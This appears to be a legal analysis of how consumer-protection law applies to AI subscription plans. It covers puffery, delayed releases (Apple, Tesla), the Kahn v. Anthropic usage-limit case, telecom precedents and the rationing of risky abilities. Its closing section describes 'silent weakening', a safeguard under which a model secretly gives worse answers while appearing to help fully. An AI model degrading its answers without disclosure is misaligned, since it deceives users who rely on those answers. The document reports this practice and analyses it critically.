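Puffery is a boast too vague or too obviously exaggerated for reasonable buyers to rely on. In Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed (1997), the Ninth Circuit treated the slogan "Less is More" for grass seed as puffery, but not the claim "50% Less Mowing", which a test could disprove. The European directive also allows exaggerations that nobody would take literally. But the FTC rejected a puffery defence from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because its other exaggerated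 claims led buyers to take the phrase as a sign of real superiority.

A lab that describes its own models as "most capable" is probably making a factual claim rather than engaging in puffery. Labs publish test scores that rank their models against each other, so a buyer can check whether a plan includes the company's top-ranked model. A slogan such as "the world's most helpful AI" would be much harder to disprove.

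### Statements about the future

Safety decisions often upset plans, so the law on predictions matters a great deal to a lab that announces release dates.

Under section 4 of the Australian Consumer Law, a statement about the future is misleading if the person making it lacks reasonable grounds for it. A court will assume there were none unless that person produces some evidence of them. A predicted date can therefore turn out wrong without being misleading if the seller can show what it knew at the time and why that supported the date.

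US law has no equivalent presumption, and an honest prediction that fails is usually not deception. A customer who sues for fraud over a broken promise must show that the seller never meant to keep it. Carelessness isn't enough. In Tarmann v. State Farm (1991), a California appeals court held that negligent misrepresentation covers statements about past or existing facts, not promises. The customer's best argument is often that the prediction implies a claim about the present. For example, "The model arrives next month" may imply that the model is nearly finished and that the company knows of no serious obstacle.

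The FTC can challenge an advertising claim more easily than private plaintiffs can. It treats an objective claim as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for it, because buyers assume the seller had one. California's public prosecutors can also demand the evidence behind a claim, but a state appeals court ruled in the King Bio case (2003) that private plaintiffs cannot and must prove that the claim was false or misleading.

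The EU and UK have no general rule like section 4. Their courts ask whether the prediction would deceive the average consumer, and the directive expressly covers false information about a product's availability and the trader's commitments. The EU's only specific rule on promises about the future covers environmental claims, which need a clear and verifiable plan.

### Apple Intelligence

The closest precedent for a delayed model is Apple's delayed upgrade to its voice assistant, Siri. Apple showed an AI-powered version of Siri at its developer conference in June 2024 and started advertising it. According to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026), Apple said the features would arrive with that autumn's new iPhones. The iPhone 16 went on sale in September without them. According to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action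 Over Delayed Siri Features* (2026), Apple postponed the features in March 2025 and withdrew its advertisements, which had been running for months.

Peter Landsheft sued Apple on 19 March 2025 in the federal court in San Jose, alleging false advertising and unfair competition (Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025)). Seven related cases joined his, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. The plaintiffs said they had paid a price premium, the extra amount that buyers pay because of a misleading claim.

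In April 2025, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that Apple change or drop the words "Available Now". Apple's website had put them above a group of features, some of which were unavailable, and the watchdog found the explanatory notes too inconspicuous to correct the impression that customers could already use them all.

Apple and the plaintiffs filed a $250 million settlement on 5 May 2026. The Next Web reported that it covers roughly 36 million American owners who bought an iPhone 16 or iPhone 15 Pro between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, and pays $25 to $95 a device. The fund comes to about $7 per owner, so it can pay that much only if most owners don't claim. The court has given preliminary approval, according to *Apple Intelligence False Advertising*, a page by Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the plaintiffs. Apple denies wrongdoing,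 and no court has found it liable.

The settlement therefore indicates how much such a claim can cost a company, but it is weak evidence of what the law is. Apple delayed its features because they weren't ready, whereas a lab might withhold a finished model because it is dangerous. Buyers are in much the same position either way, since they paid for something the company advertised but did not deliver. Less money would be at stake with a monthly subscription. An iPhone buyer had already paid hundreds of dollars when Apple announced the delay, but a subscriber to the example plan could cancel after losing part of one $200 payment.

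### Tesla's "Full Self-Driving"

In early 2017, Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 for two driver-assistance packages, one of which the company called Full Self-Driving. He later sued, saying he had relied on Tesla's statement on its website that its cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves, and on a prediction by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

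In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed California buyers to sue as a group over the hardware claim but not over the predicted road trip. She based the distinction on how many people had seen each claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel*, 2025). The hardware claim had been on Tesla's website for almost eight years. Musk had mentioned the road trip only four times, and two of his posts received about 2,300 and 300 reactions.

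Tesla pointed out that its website had also said self-driving depended on software validation and regulatory approval. Lin held that this did not cancel the hardware claim, because a buyer could believe both. The notice might even have made matters worse by leading buyers to blame regulators for a delay with technical causes, even though Tesla had never applied for the approval it needed in California. A lab that advertises a model as "coming soon, subject to safety review" takes a similar risk if the real reason for the delay is a shortage of computing power.

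The Ninth Circuit threw out Lin's order on 16 October 2026. The judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether Tesla's claims were false, and the case continues. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

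Under the ruling, where an AI company makes a claim matters almost as much as how the company words it. If the example plan's slogan appears beside the payment button, everyone who subscribes on the website has had it on screen, just as every shopper handles a product's label. A help-centre article or a chief executive's post reaches only a fraction of those buyers. People who subscribe through a phone's app store may not see the website's slogan at all.

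Regulators don't have to prove what each buyer saw. On 16 December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles decided that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's cars could not drive themselves when it advertised them under those names, and still could not at the time of the decision. Tesla had already changed the longer name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by 17 February 2026 and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). It also challenged the decision in court, complaining that the department had unfairly portrayed it as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false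 advertising ruling*.

In October 2026, Tesla changed the name of "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but kept the old name in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Similarly, if a lab sells the same plan worldwide, a slogan it can defend in California may be challenged in Germany.

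### The wording of the labs' plan pages

Anthropic and OpenAI now mostly identify the models in their plans by name. In late November 2026, Anthropic's plan comparison had separate rows for Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, but none for Mythos. Anthropic uses vaguer selling points elsewhere, for example in *What is the Max plan?*, a help page for its $100 plan, and *Where builders push boundaries*, a sales page from 2025. In late October 2026, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* listed prices and named models without calling any of them the best, though OpenAI has made bolder claims elsewhere.

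Google and xAI used similar language when they launched their most expensive plans in 2025. The table sorts the companies' wording by how easily a customer could hold them to it.

| Company and plan | Wording | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Max and Ultra | Fable models are "a standard part of your plan" | Enforceable promise |
| OpenAI Pro 500 | The plan "includes GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast" | Enforceable promise |
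| OpenAI Pro, early 2026 | "full access to our most powerful model, GPT-5.2 Pro" | Enforceable for the named model; "most powerful" depends on context |
| OpenAI Pro, another help page | "access to our most capable Pro model" | Depends on context |
| Google AI Ultra, May 2025 | Access to Google's most capable models | Depends on context |
| Anthropic Max | "priority access to our newest features and models" | Depends on context |
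| xAI SuperGrok Heavy, July 2025 | Early access to new features | Depends on context |
| Anthropic Max, 2025 | "Access to the latest and greatest" | Puffery if it stood alone |
| Anthropic Max, plan card | "Get the most out of Claude" | Puffery |

Promises about which models a plan includes are the easiest to enforce because anyone can check them. Anthropic tells Max and Ultra subscribers that their plans include the Fable models, and tells Pro subscribers that they must buy usage credits to use them. A Max subscriber who could not select Fable would have a simple complaint. Anthropic also states that plans are "subject to change" at its discretion, which raises a contract question if it later removes a model. Claims about how much Fable use a plan includes are claims about quantity, the kind at issue in Kahn v. Anthropic.

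Context can narrow a superlative. By writing "our most capable Pro model", OpenAI compared the model only with others in its Pro line, so a stronger research model would not make the claim false. When OpenAI wrote "our most powerful model, GPT-5.2 Pro", it named the model buyers would get, but it also ranked that model above every other model OpenAI had. Context can also turn a superlative into a promise. Under "the latest and greatest", Anthropic told Max customers in 2025 that they would get Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and other updates before customers on other plans.

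Claims about early access differ in ways that buyers could easily miss, and warnings about its limits help most when buyers see them before they pay. Anthropic has offered Pro subscribers early access to new features, which don't necessarily include models, while it offers Max subscribers priority access to both new features and new models. OpenAI's business customers can turn on a setting called Early Model Access, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't automatically give their staff GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tells Plus subscribers that the available models change during rollouts and that they should check the menu in the app.

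### Four phrases for the example plan

Suppose the seller of the example plan finishes a stronger model, finds in testing that it can break into hospital networks, and postpones its release. Whether the seller has misled subscribers depends on which phrase it used to sell the plan.

Delaying the release of a stronger model doesn't by itself make it false to say that a plan includes "our most capable models". The seller described what the plan included, and subscribers still have the best models on general sale. The legal risk grows if the seller sells the stronger model to vetted organisations while the claim stays on the plan page, because the FTC could argue that a reasonable buyer might expect that model too. A private plaintiff in California would have a harder case if the page listed the included models near the claim. The outcome might depend on a survey of what buyers thought they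 were getting.

Adding "generally available" to the phrase "our most capable models" removes most of the risk of misleading customers, because a model that the seller has postponed or restricted is not generally available. The phrase can still mislead if the best public model costs extra, as Fable does on Anthropic's Pro plan, and the seller doesn't say so clearly. It is also harder to apply when any subscriber can ask for the restricted model, as Claude subscribers now can with Mythos. A model that requires the company's approval is probably still not generally available, but a seller could avoid the dispute by naming the models the plan includes.

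Subscribers promised **"early access to new models"** would reasonably expect to get a new model before some other group, but not by a particular date, so a delay that affects everybody leaves the claim true. The claim is harder to defend when a release is restricted. A Max customer whom Anthropic had told to expect to be "among the first" could object that some 200 organisations in Project Glasswing got the model earlier. Anthropic could reply that the phrase refers to the order in which it serves its subscription plans, which is how most people would probably read it. The seller would be in more trouble if every plan always received new models on the same day, because subscribers would be paying for a priority that didn't exist.

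"The new model arrives next month" is the claim that a safety delay can most easily make misleading, and the outcome depends on what the seller knew and when. Suppose the seller publishes the advertisement on 1 March, its testers report the hospital problem on 10 March, and it announces the delay on 20 March.

Someone who subscribed on 5 March saw a prediction that later proved wrong. In Australia, the seller would have to produce evidence that, on 1 March, an April release was realistic. This would be difficult if it had not started the tests that the release depended on. An American subscriber would have to show that the seller didn't believe its own date or had misrepresented how ready the model was. The FTC could ask what the date was based on.

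Someone who subscribed on 15 March has a stronger claim everywhere, because by then the seller knew of a serious obstacle and was still advertising the date. If the advertisement is still up on 25 March, it is false. Apple had this problem when its advertisements ran for months after the phones had shipped without the features. A lab can avoid much of this by stopping the advertisement as soon as testers find something that could delay the release, before it has decided what to do.

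The phrase "we plan to release the model next month if it passes our safety tests" is legally safer than an unconditional promise, because a reasonable buyer would understand that the date may slip. But the seller is also claiming that it has such a plan, that it is testing the model or will do so, and that the results will affect the release. If its executives had already decided to wait until autumn for commercial reasons, all of these claims would be misleading.

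### Publicity about unreleased models

One objection to judging labs by their plan pages alone is that a lab also publicizes its skill at building models when it announces that it has built one too dangerous to release. People may subscribe because of that reputation, or because they assume they will get something close to the model in the news. On this view, the announcement is an advertisement for the subscription, and consumer law should treat it as one.

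A company can't escape advertising law by putting its claims in a press release. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public letters and press releases about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, because Nike had made factual claims about its own business to an audience that included its customers. A lab's announcement about its newest model could fall under the same rule. In Europe, a communication is a commercial practice if it is directly connected with promoting or selling a product to consumers. A launch announcement often meets that test, but a technical safety report may not.

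An advertisement is unlawful only if it misleads. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it disclosed both the model's power and its absence from the plans. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. A reader who subscribed anyway, hoping for a good product from a strong company, was not mistaken about the model's ability or its availability. Some people will have seen only a headline about an AI that can hack anything, but a newspaper wrote that headline, not the company, and the Tesla ruling shows how hard it is to prove what each buyer saw.

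The objection is stronger when a lab features the unreleased model in its sales material. Results for a restricted model on a plan page, next to the subscribe button, could easily give buyers the impression that they will get that performance. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which includes Mythos-only scores for hacking and protein design, comes closer to giving that impression than its plan pages do. The scores are labeled accurately, but a biologist who skims them and buys a Max plan may still expect help from Fable with protein questions that it will pass to a weaker model.

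## Claims about how much service a plan includes

AI companies limit how much each customer may use a model, so a subscriber can get the right model and still not get enough of it. Advertising about quantity is easier to check than advertising about quality because it can include a number, such as "20x more usage." In Kahn v. Anthropic, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in November 2026 that subscribers could sue over the "20x" claim.

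The ruling matters to a lab that withholds part of a model, even though the dispute did not involve safety, because the lab might ration a risky ability instead of blocking it. For example, it might let subscribers use the ability for a few hours a week.

### Five-hour and weekly limits

Claude's paid plans limited usage both per five-hour session and per week. A subscriber who used up the session allowance had to wait for the next session, and one who used up the weekly allowance had to wait for the week to reset or pay for more. Anthropic sold three paid plans to individuals: Pro at $17 to $20 a month, Max 5x at $100 and Max 20x at $200. Max 5x gave five times Pro's allowance per session and Max 20x gave twenty times, but their weekly allowances were smaller multiples of Pro's.

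Karl Kahn, a subscriber from Washington, D.C., sued Anthropic on 14 June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* reported that he wanted refunds for subscribers and permission to sue on behalf of them all. In *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief*, Kahn (2026) calculated the weekly multiples from Anthropic's emails. When the company announced weekly limits around 28 July 2025, it emailed each plan's subscribers separately and told them how many hours most of them could expect from Claude Sonnet 4, one of its models at the time. A Pro subscriber thinking of upgrading therefore did not see the figures for Max.

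| Plan | Weekly hours of Sonnet 4, from the emails | Weekly hours if the advertised multiple applied | Multiple of Pro's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | 40–80 | 1 |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 200–400 | 3.5 |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 800–1,600 | 6 |

The multiples are the same at both ends of each range, so 140 is 3.5 times 40 and 280 is 3.5 times 80. Some figures exceed the 168 hours in a week because a subscriber can run several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at once.

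For Opus 4, a stronger model, Max 5x subscribers could expect 15 to 35 hours a week and Max 20x subscribers 24 to 40. Max 20x cost twice as much as Max 5x and gave 1.1 to 1.6 times as many hours. Anthropic gave Pro subscribers no figure for Opus. If they got a fifth of the Max 5x hours, Max 20x gave six to eight times as many hours as Pro.

These are estimates for "most" users of two models in 2025, and Anthropic warned that they would vary with the size of a customer's project. The ratios may have differed for later models. Anthropic's records would show how much subscribers actually received, and plaintiffs can usually ask for such records if their lawsuit gets past its first stage.

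Kahn also found that one full session on Max 20x could use 15% of his weekly allowance, so about seven would exhaust it. If the 2025 ratios still held, a Max 5x subscriber could fill about 16 sessions before running out, and a Pro subscriber about 22. Sessions on those plans were much smaller, so subscribers got less done in total. But the customer who paid most could be the first to hit the weekly limit, and some of the complaints Kahn collected describe this. One subscriber's allowance had lasted until Saturday on Max 5x, but on Max 20x half of the week's allowance was gone by the third day.

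### The route to the payment page

According to Kahn, a buyer on Claude's website first agreed to Anthropic's terms and then saw a page of plans, where the entry for Max read "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro". The next screen repeated both multiples, offered a 50% saving on Max 20x, and asked for payment. The 50% figure is correct only if Max 20x provides four times as much usage as Max 5x for twice the price. According to the figures in the emails, Max 20x provided 1.7 times as much weekly usage of Sonnet 4 as Max 5x.

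A note at the bottom of the plans page read "Usage limits apply". The words "usage limits" linked to a page of advice on making an allowance last, which linked to an article about the Max plan. That article mentioned sessions and said that weekly limits reset after seven days. A further article compared usage to a "conversation budget". None of these pages gave an amount in tokens, messages or hours, and buyers could subscribe without opening any of them.

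Kahn wants to represent everyone in the United States who has bought a Max plan on the website or desktop app since 9 April 2025. The class excludes people who subscribed through a phone's app store, which probably makes the case easier to bring as a class action. The problem that defeated the Tesla drivers' class is less likely to arise here, because everyone in Kahn's class paid through screens that he says showed the multiples.

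The start date may cause more trouble because it falls more than three months before Anthropic announced the weekly limits. Someone who subscribed in May 2025 saw a multiple before any weekly limit contradicted it, so their complaint is really that Anthropic changed the plan afterwards.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic asked the court to dismiss all the claims. Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026) summarises its argument that the plan terms clearly referred to extra usage per session, and that the plaintiffs needed "impermissible leaps" to read them differently. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* describes a later filing, in which the company said that the subscribers were ignoring what its promises stated. Anthropic also argued that its website disclosed the weekly limits and the rules for adjusting them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic因Claude Max“5倍20倍用量”宣传被诉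 美国法院裁定需应诉* (2026), a Chinese-language report.

This defence has some merit. The multiples were accurate for a session, and a heavy user runs into the session limit several times a day. Anthropic had also told subscribers about weekly limits directly. Kahn had been on the Pro plan since June 2025, so he presumably received the July email and knew that some weekly limit existed when he upgraded to Max the following January. But he could have learned that the limit cancelled most of the advertised multiple only by comparing his email with one that Anthropic had sent to other people.

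### The ruling of 6 November 2026

By then a second subscriber, Solomon Smith, had joined the case. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue in his *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a valid claim, so Tse did not find that Anthropic had misled anyone. He noted that courts rarely dismiss a case this early on the ground that no reasonable consumer could have been deceived.

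Tse's main reason was that Anthropic charged by the month, so customers who paid five or ten times as much could plausibly expect the advertised multiple over a month. They got that multiple per session, under weekly limits that rose by less. The advertisement never used the word "month", so Tse inferred a monthly measure from the way Anthropic sold the plan. Most AI companies also bill consumers monthly.

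He was also not persuaded by the explanation on Anthropic's website, which he described as "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages". *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest list of what survived.

| Claim | Tse's decision |
|---|---|
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act, Smith | Allowed |
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act, Kahn | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
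| Negligent misrepresentation | Allowed |
| Breach of contract | Allowed |
| Unfair Competition Law | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
| False Advertising Law | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
| Implied covenant of good faith | Apparently dismissed, with leave to amend |

Kahn's own claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act failed because he had not shown that he used the plan for personal purposes. He had asserted personal use, but he had also described using Claude Code for programming and having to stop work when he ran out of usage, and Tse wanted more detail. Smith had complained of having to change "how he worked", and Tse let his claim through. Such a claim can depend on a few sentences about what a subscriber does with a chatbot.

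Anthropic had also argued that a Claude subscription is neither a "good" nor a "service" under the act. Tse rejected that argument, at least for now, although a judge of the same court had held in Ferrington v. McAfee (2010) that downloaded antivirus software was neither. If Tse had accepted it, customers could not have used the act to complain about an AI plan, whether the complaint concerned hours or models.

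Private plaintiffs can get only restitution and injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law. Federal judges in California often dismiss claims under these laws when damages on another claim would be enough. This may explain why both claims failed here while the claims for misrepresentation and breach of contract survived on the same facts.

The survival of the contract claim suggests that "20x more usage than Pro" may be a term of the contract as well as an advertisement. If so, a subscriber who got six times as much usage received less than the contract promised, whether or not anyone was misled.

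### Limits tightened during a billing period

The plaintiffs also objected that Anthropic had tightened usage limits partway through periods customers had already paid for. Constantin reports that Tse rejected this claim, which was probably the one made under the implied covenant of good faith.

The result is consistent with Anthropic's point that it "never promised" fixed usage rates. Defining Max's allowance as a multiple of Pro's fixes the ratio between them but not the amount of either. If Anthropic cut every plan's usage by a third, a Max subscriber would lose a third of the service but still get the same multiple of Pro's allowance. To win a claim over the cut itself, the subscriber would need a promise about quantity, or a reason why Anthropic could not use the discretion it had reserved.

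This part of the ruling is a weak basis for further conclusions, because the plaintiffs may plead the claim again and one trial judge's decision does not bind another. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) gives 2 December as the deadline for an amended complaint, and 16 December as the deadline for Anthropic to answer the current complaint if the plaintiffs do not amend it. It is unclear whether they have done so.

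In early November, Anthropic replaced Max 20x with a plan called Ultra, at the same $200 price. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic promises Ultra customers ten times Pro's weekly allowance and drops the five-hour limit for those who verify their accounts. Anthropic now promises customers on the $100 plan five times Pro's allowance both per session and per week. The advertised multiple for the top plan has fallen from 20 to 10, but it now refers to the weekly limit, which heavy users had complained about.

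### Disclosures behind links

Courts don't always side with buyers who misread clear advertisements. Tse took his statement of the reasonable consumer test from Bodenburg v. Apple (2025), which the subscriber lost. Lisa Bodenburg had paid for 200 gigabytes of online storage and expected Apple to add it to the 5 gigabytes that every user gets free, but she got 200 in total. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case because Apple had delivered what it advertised, and the extra 5 gigabytes were her own assumption. Kahn also assumes something, that "more usage" means more over a month. This assumption is more natural than Bodenburg's, because it would be odd to pay by the month for an increase that applied to only part of the billing period.

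A qualification can fail to correct a misleading claim even when it appears on the same page. In *Saucedo v. Beats Electronics*, which the same San Francisco court decided in July 2026, the seller had advertised headphones as offering "the same seamless compatibility" with Apple and Android phones. *Beats plausibly deceived consumers with Android feature claims* (2026) explains that a footnote listed the devices and software a buyer needed, but not which features worked with which phones. Some of the buyer's legal claims survived. Similarly, buyers can learn from "Usage limits apply" that the plan isn't unlimited, which they would have guessed, but not that the multiple lasts only five hours at a time.

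In its 2013 guide to online advertising, the FTC advised sellers to put a limitation in the claim itself, where practical, instead of in a separate disclosure. For Max, that would have meant writing "20x more usage per session". The FTC accepted links for some details if they were clearly labeled and led straight to the information. But it warned sellers not to use a link for anything integral to the claim, and advised them to check how many people click. A company can usually find that out, so if it relies on a linked page, it may have to explain in court why it thought customers had read it.

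### AT&T's unlimited data

The same problem arose with mobile phone plans a decade earlier. AT&T sold smartphone plans with "unlimited" data until 2010 and let existing customers keep them. In 2011 it began slowing these customers' connections for the rest of the billing period once they had used a set amount of data, in some cases as little as two gigabytes. The FTC sued in October 2014, alleging that AT&T had slowed service for at least 3.5 million customers, some by nearly 90%, which made it difficult to browse the web or watch video.

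AT&T answered that the data was unlimited because customers could keep downloading at the lower speed. It also said it had warned them through notices on their bills and a press release that led to nearly 2,000 news stories. The FTC pointed to AT&T's own focus groups, in which customers had disliked the idea of slowing data more the longer they discussed it. The researchers had advised the company to say little about it.

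The FTC accused AT&T of deception for failing to disclose the slowdown adequately, and of unfairness for imposing it on people who had signed long contracts for unlimited data and faced a fee if they left early. No court decided either point. The parties spent years arguing over whether the FTC had authority over a phone company, and the full Ninth Circuit ruled in 2018 that it did. AT&T paid $60 million in November 2019 to end the case. It also agreed not to advertise the speed or amount of its data, including as "unlimited", without prominently disclosing any material restrictions. The FTC said the disclosures could not be in fine print or behind hyperlinks.

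A settlement binds only the company that signs it. But any AI company that puts a usage limit behind a link now does so after the FTC publicly told another subscription business to stop that practice.

### Broadband speeds in Australia

Australian courts have gone further and decided such cases. In 2010 the Federal Court found that Optus, a large telecoms company, had misled customers about how much data its broadband plans included. Optus advertised a big monthly allowance that it divided between peak and off-peak hours. When customers used up the peak part, Optus slowed their connection to 64 kilobits per second at all hours, which made any remaining off-peak data nearly useless. In 2012 an appeal court reduced the penalty from A$5.26 million to A$3.61 million. This is the older case closest to Kahn, because Optus advertised a quantity and a second limit stopped many customers from using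 all of it.

Later cases concerned Telstra, Optus and TPG, three of Australia's main internet providers, which sold plans with top speeds of 50 or 100 megabits per second to households whose copper lines could not carry them. The companies had promised to check each line within a certain time, tell the customer if it was too slow, and offer a remedy, but they failed to do so for nearly 120,000 customers. In November 2022 the Federal Court ordered Telstra to pay A$15 million in penalties, Optus A$13.5 million and TPG A$5 million. The companies might have had a defence if they had kept their promise, because few customers are misled for long when an honest "up to 100" claim is promptly corrected. A lab that promises to tell subscribers when it changes their limits takes on a similar duty.

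In October and November 2020, Telstra moved nearly 9,000 customers of its cheaper brand, Belong, from a service with upload speeds of up to 40 megabits per second to one with a maximum of 20, without telling them. It did not lower their bills, although the new service cost Telstra A$7 a month less for each customer. Many households probably never noticed, since few people upload much. In 2025, in ACCC v Telstra, the Federal Court ordered Telstra to pay A$18 million. The original description of the service had been accurate, but Telstra misled these customers by letting them go on believing it after the switch.

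| Case | What the seller advertised | What limited it | What the seller knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn v. Anthropic | "5x or 20x more usage" | Weekly limits that rose by less | Its own emails gave the weekly hours for each plan |
| FTC v. AT&T Mobility | "Unlimited" data | Slower speeds after as little as 2 gigabytes | Its focus groups had disliked the idea |
| ACCC v Optus | A large monthly data allowance | Very slow speeds once the peak part ran out | It had written the rule |
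| ACCC v Telstra, Optus and TPG | Speeds of 50 or 100 megabits, with a check on each line | The customer's copper line | It had promised to check |
| ACCC v Telstra (Belong) | Uploads of up to 40 megabits | A switch to 20 | It had made the switch |

In every case the seller attracted buyers with a number or an absolute word and disclosed the limit less visibly or not at all. The seller also had information that would have corrected the buyers' belief, and most buyers couldn't get it themselves. These cases don't require proof that the seller knew the true figure, but such proof makes them much easier to win, because a company that has emailed customers their weekly hours can't plausibly say the figure was too uncertain to advertise.

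The Australian results carry more weight than the American ones because the courts found that Optus and Telstra broke the law. AT&T settled without such a finding, and the court in Kahn has so far decided only that the argument deserves a hearing.

### Rationing a dangerous ability

Suppose the seller of the example plan also promises "20 times more usage than Basic". Basic is the seller's $20 plan and includes ten hours a week with the best model, so the example plan includes 200. The seller's testers then find that the model can break into hospital networks if it works on the task for most of a day. Shorter security jobs seem safe, and defenders need the model for them. The seller therefore limits security work to five hours a week on every plan and leaves everything else unchanged.

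A novelist's allowance hasn't changed, but a subscriber who tests the security of computer networks now gets five hours on either the $20 or the $200 plan. For that kind of work, the $200 plan includes the same amount of use as the $20 plan, not the advertised 20 times as much. If the seller had instead halved every allowance, the $20 plan would include five hours and the $200 plan 100, and the advertisement would still be accurate. The targeted cut harms far fewer people but is more likely to make the claim false. A lab that wants to ration by risk would be safer advertising hours for each kind of work, or not advertising a multiple.

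Whether the claim misleads enough people is less certain than in Kahn. The weekly limits in Kahn applied to every Max subscriber and could stop any heavy user. The cap here affects only subscribers who do security work, who may be too few to count as a significant portion of buyers. If the plan page shows a programmer hunting for software flaws, a court could ask how security testers in particular would understand the claim. But many security testers will be buying for their jobs and would have the same problem as Kahn under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act.

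Timing would also help the lab that sells the example plan. It did not know about the danger when its first subscribers signed up, so the claim they relied on was true. Anthropic, by contrast, set both of its limits itself and kept advertising the multiples for more than a year after announcing the weekly limits. The lab's first subscribers would have to argue that it had no right to change the plan. That depends on the contract's variation clause, and Tse's view of limits tightened within a billing period would not help them. But anyone who subscribes after the cap takes effect, while the plan page still promises 20 times more usage, can make almost the same argument as Kahn.

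The seller also has to tell existing subscribers about the cap. Telstra was liable because it did not tell customers that they were paying for something they no longer had, and a good reason for the switch would not have corrected their mistaken belief. A short email on the day the cap takes effect would largely meet this requirement. It might also reduce complaints, since a security tester who hits an unexplained limit after five hours will probably assume that the company is saving money.

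A safety limit might deserve different treatment only in that its exact threshold could be kept secret, since publishing it could help an attacker plan around the limit, for example by splitting a break-in across several accounts. But buyers don't need the threshold to avoid being misled about the multiple. A sentence beside the claim, such as "security work has a much lower weekly limit on every plan", would tell them enough before they pay. "Usage limits apply" would not be enough, for the same reason that it did not help Anthropic.

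The seller's motive matters little to a claim of deception. AT&T wanted to relieve its network and Telstra saved A$7 a customer, but a buyer who pays for 200 hours and gets five is just as misled whatever the reason. Motive matters more under the implied covenant of good faith and the US unfairness test, where a lab could weigh the protection of hospitals against the hours its customers lost. To rely on a safety motive, the lab would need test results from before it imposed the cap, and the cap would have to match those results. A cap that also shortened the novelist's sessions would look like rationing for lack of computing power.

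## Silent weakening, visible fallback and refusal

A subscriber can have the right model and plenty of hours left and still not get the model's best answer. If the lab thinks a request is dangerous, it can refuse to answer, pass the request to a weaker model and say so, or have the strong model give a worse answer without telling the customer. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard of the last kind, and announced within two days that it would make the safeguard visible.

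### What the customer knows and pays

The table compares the three methods for a customer who pays by the token.

| | What the customer sees | Which model answers | What the customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent weakening | An ordinary answer | The strong model, held back | Presumably the strong model's full price |
| Visible fallback | A notice, and the name of the model that answered | A weaker model | The weaker model's price, sometimes plus a charge for the blocked request |
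| Refusal | A message that the lab has declined the request | None | Nothing, or the cost of reading the request, depending on the subject |

A customer can respond to a refusal by trying a rival's model, or to a visible fallback by deciding whether the weaker answer is good enough. Silent weakening takes away that choice, and the customer's loss can be far greater than the price of the answer. An engineer who gets a poor design and believes it is the best a frontier model can do might spend two weeks building it.

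Some products make a fallback more visible than others. In Anthropic's apps, the user gets a notice and a label on the answer, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that, when Fable 5 launched, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log. Professional testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. Users of other companies' apps built on Anthropic's API see only what those companies choose to show.

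### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

The hidden safeguard applied to work on building frontier AI models, while the safeguards for hacking, biology and chemistry triggered a visible fallback. Anthropic explained in the system card that it did not want to speed up developers whose systems might be as risky as its own but less well protected, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

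*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would make answers less effective by altering the user's prompt or the model itself, rather than switching to another model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A longer quotation in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* includes Anthropic's statement that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

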